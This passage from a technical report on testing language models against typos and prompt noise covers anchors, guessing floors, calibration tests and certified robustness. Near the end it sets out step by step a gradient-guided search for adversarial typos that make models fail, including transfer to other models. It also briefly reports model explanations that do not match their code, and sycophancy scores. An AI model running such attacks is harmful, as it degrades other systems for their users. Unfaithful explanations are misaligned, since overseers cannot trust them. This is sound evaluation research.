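| Jargon substitution | 56% | 46% |
| Meaning-changing word swaps | 46% | 34% |

These are median pass rates. Hiding one name lowered the pass rate after deletion by about 20 points. With the name visible, the deletion result looks like very high tolerance of noise, especially since the models failed 8 to 15 per cent of the problems before any editing.

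The deletion result needs two cautions. The study tested six models overall, but its table of observations shows that only three of them (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) took the deletion test. The paper also describes the deepest level as a loss of 90 per cent of the prompt, which doesn't match its stated method. Removing 10 per cent of the remaining tokens ten times leaves

0.9^10 = 35 per cent.

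If each step removed 10 per cent of the remaining text, reducing a description to 10 per cent of its original length would take 22 steps. A 100-word description would still have about 35 words after ten steps, which may well be enough to identify a familiar exercise. If the program instead removed 10 per cent of the original length each time, nine steps would leave 10 per cent and the tenth would leave nothing.

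The 65 per cent pass rate doesn't measure pure guessing either, because the prompts without function names still contained the surviving words and the function's signature, which lists its inputs and often their types. The researchers acknowledge that these traces may let a model identify the original problem. They also required every reply to be code, so a model couldn't ask about the missing words.

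The word swaps tested the opposite ability, noticing a change that matters. With the function name intact, only 54 per cent of the generated programs failed the original tests. The paper counts such a failure as a response to a reversed quantifier (a word such as "max" or "all"). The true rate could be lower, because a program can also fail when the model misunderstands the new instructions or makes an ordinary coding mistake. It could also be higher, because the instructions to Claude allowed any one-word substitution, and some of the edited tasks may have had the same solution as the original.

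Replacing words with jargon has the same problem. In one exercise, a program has to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The researchers changed "characters" to "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms, and all six models kept splitting the text at spaces. The paper treats this as a failure to adapt. But a careful programmer might do the same, because spaces still divide the text whatever the units are called.

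The models' explanations often did not reflect what their code did. The researchers measured how much each explanation of a jargon-filled task differed from the explanation of the original. When an explanation had changed substantially, the code that came with it still passed the original tests more than half the time. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than ordinary models. They returned the original solution 4 percentage points more often on the jargon tasks and about as often on the word swaps.

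### Answer options

Answer options can reveal a lot about a missing question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the options from three sets of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer position, with a margin of up to 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this. The models seemed to compare the options, and could sometimes work out what the question had been.

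Small models can learn these patterns too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose the correct answer from the options alone, and the model beat random guessing. One such pattern is that the correct option can be the odd one out.

Shortcuts based on the answer options may matter little when the model can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to expose models that rely too heavily on the options. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to do this when also given the question. But as a noise test makes the question harder to read, a model may switch to using the options.

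The usual guessing floor of 25 per cent is too low for many four-option tests because a model can answer correctly without reading the task. In this invented example, noise affects the question but not the options.

| Letters replaced in the question | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 76% | 58% | 48% | 46% |

With an assumed floor of 25 per cent, the midpoint is 57.5 per cent and the comprehension threshold is 41 per cent of letters. But in the last column, the model gets 46 per cent right with no legible question. Using that as the floor raises the midpoint to 68 per cent and lowers the threshold to 29 per cent of letters. If the measured floor were above 57.5 per cent, the curve would never reach the first midpoint, and the model would seem to tolerate any amount of noise.

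Measuring the floor corrects for questions that a model can answer from the options alone, but not for options that make a damaged question easier to read. If the options are Oslo, Lima, Rome and Cairo, a model can answer as soon as it makes out "Norway", which is much easier than reading the whole question. The test then measures how much noise it takes to hide that one word.

### A clean document beside a damaged question

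Many applications give a model a document along with the user's question. The user's typos affect only the question, and the document may contain so little besides the answer that the model hardly needs the question.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, both from memory and with the correct documents supplied. The questions came from three sets, two general and one biomedical, with typos in 10 or 25 per cent of the words. Accuracy fell sharply when the models answered from memory. With the correct documents, they recovered most of the loss, especially at the lower typo rate.

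A system that has to find the document using the damaged question lacks that tolerance. Perçin and colleagues tested the search step separately. For questions that people had typed into Google, one search method placed 65 per cent of the relevant documents among its top five results. This fell to 50 per cent with typos in 10 per cent of the words, and to 34 per cent with typos in 25 per cent.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, separated the two effects by pairing damaged questions with documents found using the clean versions. This improved the answers, but they were better still when the model also received the clean question. Typos therefore do harm partly by disrupting the document search and partly by causing the model to misread the question.

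An unsigned, self-published benchmark, *Typos Barely Hurt LLMs. Clear Prompts Matter More*, gives a rough idea of how much clean context can help. With 30 per cent of characters replaced at random, models answered 69 per cent of questions correctly with a clean document and 20 per cent without one. The post says both figures come from the same family of questions, but it also reports 20 per cent for general trivia at that noise level, so the two sets of questions may have differed. Only 45 questions had documents.

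The post also reports accuracy with half the characters replaced, grouped by what remained clean.

| Clean material | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Answer options | 8% | 8% | 58% |
| Code | 29% | 25% | 42% |
| Document | 44% | 42% | 58% |

Each row uses a different kind of task, so some of the variation in scores may come from differences in difficulty. The 8 per cent scores are below the 25 per cent that random guessing would earn if the questions had four options, possibly because the smaller models often failed to give a usable answer. The post doesn't report how well the models do when given a document and no question, so we can't tell how much of the 44 per cent required reading the question.

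### When accuracy doesn't fall at all

A flat accuracy curve is a warning sign if the noise has destroyed the information needed for the answer. Suppose a model has to decide from medical measurements whether each of 100 patients is ill, and 80 of them are healthy. A model that always answers "healthy" gets 80 per cent right, and still does when random numbers replace the measurements.

*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) turns this idea into a test of whether to trust a model to label or grade material.

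1. Measure the model's accuracy on clean inputs.
2. Corrupt the inputs at a series of increasing noise levels, and repeat the measurement several times at each level.
3. Fit a straight line, accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × noise level, to all the noisy results.
4. Test whether the slope, β₁, is significantly below zero, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.
5. Trust the model on that task only if accuracy falls significantly.

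The researchers applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with 20 worked examples in each prompt and five repetitions at each noise level. In most tasks, the model had to predict a category (classification) or a number (regression) from tables of data. For these, the program added random noise to each numerical value in proportion to how much that value normally varies. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of the original data's, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. In the text tasks, the model had to label reviews and financial news by sentiment, and the program dropped words and added typos.

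| Type of task | Data sets tested | Significant fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Table, classification | 138 | 49 (36%) |
| Table, regression | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Text, classification | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Accuracy fell steeply on some tables. On Iris, a data set of flower measurements, it fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each decibel of added noise, but on a letter-recognition data set it didn't fall at all. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that when accuracy doesn't fall, the model may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations.

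Accuracy may also hold up under noise for reasons other than the model ignoring the data. The prompts showed at most ten numerical features per example, so those for large tables may have left out the useful ones. Only one of the 17 classification data sets with more than 50 features showed a significant fall in accuracy, compared with 23 of the 48 that had ten or fewer. The program also added no noise to non-numerical columns, which may have been enough to predict the answer. A model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. And if several columns carry the same information, a model can use all of them properly and still tolerate a good deal of noise.

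The statistics can mislead in both directions. A straight line may miss a drop that occurs only at the highest noise level. But the researchers also counted a data set as noise-sensitive if accuracy fell under either of two types of random noise. With two independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent,

or about 13 of 138 data sets if noise had no effect on any of them. Of the 49 sensitive data sets, 17 responded to only one type of noise. A few labels in the full table also contradict the p-values beside them, so the counts are approximate.

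The researchers then checked whether a flat curve predicts poor performance on new data. Median accuracy was 69.1 per cent for the sensitive data sets and 61.8 per cent for the others. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

A significant decline in accuracy as noise increases doesn't prove that a model reads the task properly. A sentiment classifier that only looks for the word "excellent" will also get worse as typos hide that word. The test can therefore give a reason to distrust a model, but passing it is weak evidence that the model uses the right information.

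### Controls for anchors

An experimenter can measure what an anchor contributes by removing everything else, and then run the noise test again without the anchor.

| Anchor | Run that measures its effect | Way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised problem | Show only the first part of the problem | Write new problems |
| Function name | Show the starter code with no description | Use neutral names |
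| Answer options | Show the options with no question | Ask for a written answer |
| Clean document | Show the document with no question | Corrupt the document too, or leave it out |

The guessing floor should come from a run in which the program destroys all the unprotected text. Replacing every letter preserves word lengths and punctuation, which can be clues, so a second run that deletes the text is worth adding. If the two scores differ, the score from the letter-replacement run is the right floor for a letter-replacement curve, because the other points on the curve preserve the same clues.

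Researchers have long used a similar baseline for multiple-choice questions. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) scored the answer options without the question and noted that the result should ideally be close to random guessing. *BenchMarker* (2026) provides a ready-made prompt for newer models that tells them to choose the best answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. A second prompt checks whether that guess matches the original question. The instruction to guess matters because a model that refuses to answer would score below its real guessing floor. A similar instruction should appear at every noise level so that the floor is comparable with the rest of the curve.

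An experimenter who masks a function's name should also mask other clues to what it does, such as the title, the class name and descriptive input names. If a function is renamed `solved` but still takes an input called `palindrome_text`, the model can guess the task from the input name. If the documents have to stay free of noise because the application always supplies them, the experimenter can ask several questions with different answers about each document, so that a model that ignores the question can't get them all right.

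A model can't have memorised an unpublished problem, but it may still be familiar with that type of problem. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have memorised. Those expressions would need adapting for a noise test, because they consist almost entirely of numbers and symbols that the noise must leave unchanged. Putting the numbers into newly written stories would add text that the noise could alter.

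The last control uses edits that should change the answer. Ordinary noise must leave the correct answer unchanged, but here the experimenter deliberately changes the task and updates the answer key. For example, one version of a programming task might ask for the max price in a list and another for the min price. The experimenter gives the function a neutral name, writes separate tests for the two versions, and corrupts both prompts with the same random letters. The pair counts as solved only if both programs pass their tests.

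A model that always writes the "max" program scores 100 per cent on a test with only the first version, but zero on the pairs. Once the noise has replaced the last two letters of "max" and "min", the two prompts are identical. If the model then writes the "max" program with probability p and the "min" program otherwise, its chance of solving the pair is

p(1 − p),

which is never more than 25 per cent. The pairs should also be run without noise. If a model writes the "max" program when a clean prompt plainly asks for "min", its failure has nothing to do with damaged text.

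## What a threshold shows about robustness

An experimenter who has controlled for anchors can use comprehension thresholds to compare models. If one model's threshold is 35 per cent of letters and another's is 25, on the same tasks and with the same noise family and protected tokens, the first tolerates more of that noise. The ranking may not hold under other conditions. For example, Llama-3.1-70B beat Qwen3-30B on typos but lost to it on invisible characters.

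A threshold also gives a rough idea of how much of the text's redundancy a model can use. When the program randomly replaces 35 per cent of the letters, the earlier formula gives a loss of 2.56 bits per letter out of a maximum of 4.70, so at most 2.14 bits remain. Shannon estimated that English needs only about one bit per letter. The remaining information falls below one bit per letter when the program replaces about 59 per cent of the letters, and beyond that point no reader could reliably restore the whole text. A model with a threshold of 35 per cent therefore probably leaves some redundancy unused. The comparison is loose, because Shannon's figure is an estimate and a model can solve a problem without recovering every word.

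### From heavy noise to everyday typos

A model with a higher threshold can still do worse on lightly damaged text. Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 90 per cent and a guessing floor of 10 per cent, and their accuracy curves follow the formula

A(e) = 10 + 80 × 2^(−(e/m)^β).

Here e is the percentage of letters replaced, m is the threshold and β sets the shape of the curve. Model A has a threshold of 30% and a β of 1, so it loses accuracy from the first typo. Model B has a threshold of 20% and a β of 4, so its accuracy barely changes at first and then drops steeply.

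| Letters replaced | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90.0% | 86.4% | 81.3% | 73.5% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 50.0% |
| Model B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 86.6% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 12.4% |

Model A has the higher threshold, but with errors in 2 per cent of letters it loses 3.6 points of accuracy, while Model B loses almost nothing. Text typed on phones has close to this error rate, and at this rate Model A would give over a third more wrong answers than Model B. The curves cross at 17.5 per cent of letters, which is far more errors than people normally leave in their text.

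A test designed to locate thresholds could easily miss this difference. A hundred tasks per noise level can locate a threshold to within a few points, but an 80 per cent chance of detecting Model A's 3.6-point loss requires about 1,250 tasks at each of the two levels, or fewer if the same tasks appear at both. Anyone who cares about ordinary typos should run most of their tests at ordinary typo rates.

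Typos may change the ranking of real models too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who handle legal problems without a lawyer, put a typo in every fourth, every third or every second word of legal questions. All three models tested got worse, but by different amounts, and the paper suggests that the effect may be large enough to change their ranking. It calls this evidence preliminary and recommends larger samples. Even its lightest setting damages 25 per cent of words, more than twice the share that phone typing errors would.

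A threshold for letter noise is also a poor guide to how a model handles other changes in a prompt. *Brittlebench* found that the damage depended strongly on which part of the prompt changed. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models did when the edits affected words or added context, but it was relatively robust to padding. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and occasionally raised the open-weight models' scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* includes a kind of noise that inserts "um" and "you know" at natural pauses, which would count as zero noise on a scale of letters replaced.

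### From random to worst-case noise

Suppose that one corruption in a thousand flips a model's answer to a particular question. The chance that 100 random draws all miss it is

0.999^100 = 90 per cent.

An experimenter would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a noisy prompt that changes the answer. Ordinary typing would rarely produce one, but someone who wanted the model to fail could keep looking.

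When the amount of noise is very small, a program can test every possible corruption. The baker's problem has 60 letters, so there are 60 × 25 = 1,500 ways to replace one of them. There are about 1.1 million ways to replace two letters and 12 quadrillion ways to replace six. If one in a thousand of those six-letter corruptions flipped the answer, 12 trillion prompts would do so, but a test with 100 random draws would probably find none of them.

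Worst-case noise comes from a search for those harmful prompts. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built such a search in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*.

1. It chooses a reply that stands for failure: "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
2. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output, to find the words with the most influence on the probability of that reply.
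3. It makes a batch of candidate prompts. For each, it picks one of those words and one of its letters at random, then adds a typo: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
4. It keeps the candidate that makes the apology most likely, and returns to step 2 until it has made the required number of edits.

With one chosen edit, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 38.6 per cent. It fell to 35.4 per cent with two edits, 27.1 with four and 19.2 with eight. By interpolation, between six and seven chosen edits are enough to halve the model's accuracy.

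The researchers also compared four chosen typos with four random ones on the same benchmark.

| Model | Clean | 4 random typos | 4 chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

Random typos barely affected Gemma and Vicuna, while deliberately chosen ones lowered every model's score by at least ten points. The typos that lowered Vicuna's score were found using Mistral, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target model.

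GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 88 to 81 per cent after eight edits chosen to fool Mistral. Gan and colleagues take this as a sign that typos hardly matter to a model with human-like comprehension. But a search run against GPT-4 itself might have found more damaging typos, so the result doesn't put a limit on how far its accuracy could fall. The GPT-4 test also used only 100 problems per benchmark. All of these models are now old, and the gap between random and chosen typos could be smaller or larger in current ones.

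Worst-case tests need a stricter protection rule than random ones. Random replacement rarely turns "now" into "not", but a search for prompts that change the answer could select that edit. R2ATA, the benchmark that Gan and colleagues built from typos chosen by such a search, includes a question about which of four things an objective should not be. The search changed the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound". The expected answer is still "Broad", but a careful reader could argue for "Tie-bound" too. A person should therefore check every item in a worst-case test, not just a sample.

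### From accuracy to other behaviour

Noise can change how a model behaves even when its accuracy stays the same. In the film study described earlier, misplaced spaces changed which films Llama 3.2 recommended, although the requests had no single correct answer.

Stated confidence is another example. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested whether attacks, including typos, change how confident a model claims to be. Suppose an application has a person check every answer with a stated confidence below 80 per cent. If typos lower the model's stated confidence from 90 to 75 per cent, the person has to check every answer, even if all are still correct. If typos make the answers worse but the stated confidence stays at 90 per cent, the person won't be asked to check the wrong answers.

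Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it is honest or tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Changes in wording can affect these scores too. Rewording seems to shift sycophancy scores more than rerunning the same prompt does. But the direction of the shift varies between models and evaluations, and typos and formatting don't clearly matter less than tone. Presenting a question as hypothetical has raised sycophancy more consistently. This evidence is weak because it comes from only a few base prompts, and it can't show how a typical honesty or sycophancy score changes as noise increases.

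An accuracy threshold would be the wrong summary for such behaviour because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model lies in 1 per cent of its replies to clean prompts and 4 per cent of its replies to noisy ones, it lies four times as often, but its honesty score has dropped by only three points and is still far from a midpoint. An experimenter would need about 420 replies at each noise level for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change.

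### What a guarantee would need

No amount of random testing can prove that a model will withstand every possible edit, but a voting system can come with such a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed the method for images. Applied to a text of L words, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text. In each, keep k words chosen at random and hide the rest.
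2. Have the model answer from each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker changes r of the words. A copy that hides all of the changed words is identical to the copy that the original text would have produced, so the model's vote doesn't change. The share of possible copies that hide them all is C(L−r, k) / C(L, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attacker can influence only the remaining copies, so no answer's share of the vote can change by more than

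Δ = 1 − C(L−r, k) / C(L, k).

If each copy of a 50-word text keeps ten words and an attack changes two words of the text, the share of copies that hide both changed words is (40 × 39) / (50 × 49), or 64 per cent, so Δ is 36 per cent. If the leading answer has more than 86 per cent of the vote before the attack, it will still have a majority afterwards, whatever the two new words are.

Keeping fewer words allows a guarantee against more changes, as long as the model can still answer.

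| Words changed | Vote needed with 10 of 50 words kept | Vote needed with 5 of 50 words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 4 | no guarantee possible | 85% |
| 6 | no guarantee possible | 99% |

The guarantee covers the voting system, not the model inside it. A user who sends the same 50 words to the model once, without the vote, gets no protection. The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. The vote share is an estimate, because nobody can run every possible copy. To be 95 per cent confident that the true share is above 86 per cent, the leading answer needs about 88 per cent of the votes from 1,000 copies.

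Certificates tend to understate how much change a system can withstand. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the images against any change to eight pixels. Their system withstood changes to a median of 31 pixels under the attacks they tried.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to classify texts with hidden words. With 90 per cent of the words hidden, they certified more than half of a set of news items against any change to five words. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent when only 40 per cent of the words were hidden. For sentences from film reviews, they could certify against changes to only two words. A review's sentiment may depend on one word,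 such as "love", and hiding more than half the text removes that word from most copies.

Their guarantee is somewhat weaker than the original. They multiply Δ by an estimate of how often the model still gives the leading answer when a copy includes words in the positions the attacker changes. In the 50-word example, this would lower the required vote from 86 to about 79 per cent. But the estimate is an average over randomly chosen words, and an attacker would pick the important ones.

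Arithmetic is much harder to certify. The baker's problem has 17 words, including three numbers that the answer depends on. The system has to keep at least 14 words for most copies to include all three numbers. But then changing a single word could affect 14/17, or 82 per cent, of the votes, so no guarantee is possible. The system could treat the numbers as protected tokens and never hide them, but the guarantee would then cover only changes to the other words.

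*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports certificates for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, averaging 1.16 words per problem, compared with 0.80 for the method of Zeng and colleagues in the same test. CluCERT first has a language model cut the less important words, and the certificate applies to the shortened text. It then makes copies of that text, replacing some words with synonyms instead of hiding them, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. The proof assumes that two copies are identical whenever their kept words match. But each synonym is chosen based on the word it replaces, so an attacker's change to that word could still affect the copy. CluCERT's reported figures therefore seem closer to estimates than to guarantees.

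All of these certificates assume that the attacker only substitutes words. Inserting a single word makes them void, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*. Their system deletes words instead of leaving blanks, so it also covers insertions and deletions. If it deletes each word with probability p, the number of edits it can certify is

r = log(1 − (a − b)/2) / log p, rounded down,

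where a is a lower limit on the leading answer's vote share and b is an upper limit on the runner-up's. With 90 per cent of words deleted, even a unanimous vote certifies only six edits. On five sets of texts, the median ranged from two words for short news items to eight for satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words.

Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words, so Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, vary the deletion rate with length. They report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier methods did. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts, and in the 2024 results each certified word added between six and seven orders of magnitude, so an improvement of 30 orders probably means four or five more words.

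The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. The text systems above use between 1,000 and 6,000 copies per input, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives tens to hundreds of thousands as the usual requirement for this family of methods. This may be feasible for a small classifier, but it is impractical for a large model that reasons at length about every copy.

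A guarantee against random noise is easier to establish because it allows rare failures. If 3,000 random corruptions of a prompt all leave the answer unchanged, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand such corruptions would change it. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) aim to certify this weaker kind of robustness. They found that changes in wording shift the outputs of a model's internal components in a systematic direction, and they correct the shift with brief extra training. Such a certificate suits a service whose users make honest mistakes, but it gives little protection against someone who searches for the rare corruptions that change the answer.

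### What a report must state

Readers can't interpret "This model tolerates 35 per cent noise" without knowing how the experimenter ran the test. The table shows what a report should include, using the invented model from the start of this report and a hypothetical 500-problem test.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, temperature, reasoning setting and test date |
| Tasks | 500 newly written word problems, unpublished before the test |
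| Noise family | each chosen letter replaced with one of the other 25; code and random seed published |
| Choice of noise | three random draws per problem, with no search for the worst case |
| Unit | share of unprotected letters, with the edit distance, words affected and token growth also given |
| Protected tokens | digits, number words, units, negations and the whole instruction |
| Remaining anchors | clean numbers; no answer options or documents |
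| Grading | correct final number in any format; requests for clarification counted separately |
| Clean accuracy | 94% |
| Guessing floor | 10%, measured with every unprotected letter replaced |
| Threshold rule | midpoint between clean accuracy and guessing floor, at 52% correct |
| Threshold | 35% of letters (95% interval 33 to 37%, from resampling the problems) |
| Everyday noise | 93% correct with 2% of letters replaced |

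The model's settings matter because its performance can change with the amount of reasoning it does. *Brittlebench*, for instance, ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking to save computing power and warns that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do.

The description of the noise should be complete enough for someone else to rebuild the generator. Jain and colleagues do this in a few sentences. They list which letters can change and into what. They also state that the program draws the number of typos from a binomial distribution, as if it tossed a weighted coin for each eligible token, and that it changes only one letter per token and never deletes or swaps letters.

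The experimenter should also publish the full accuracy curve, the corrupted prompts and the model's replies. A reader who prefers another threshold rule or grader can then recalculate the result without running the model again.
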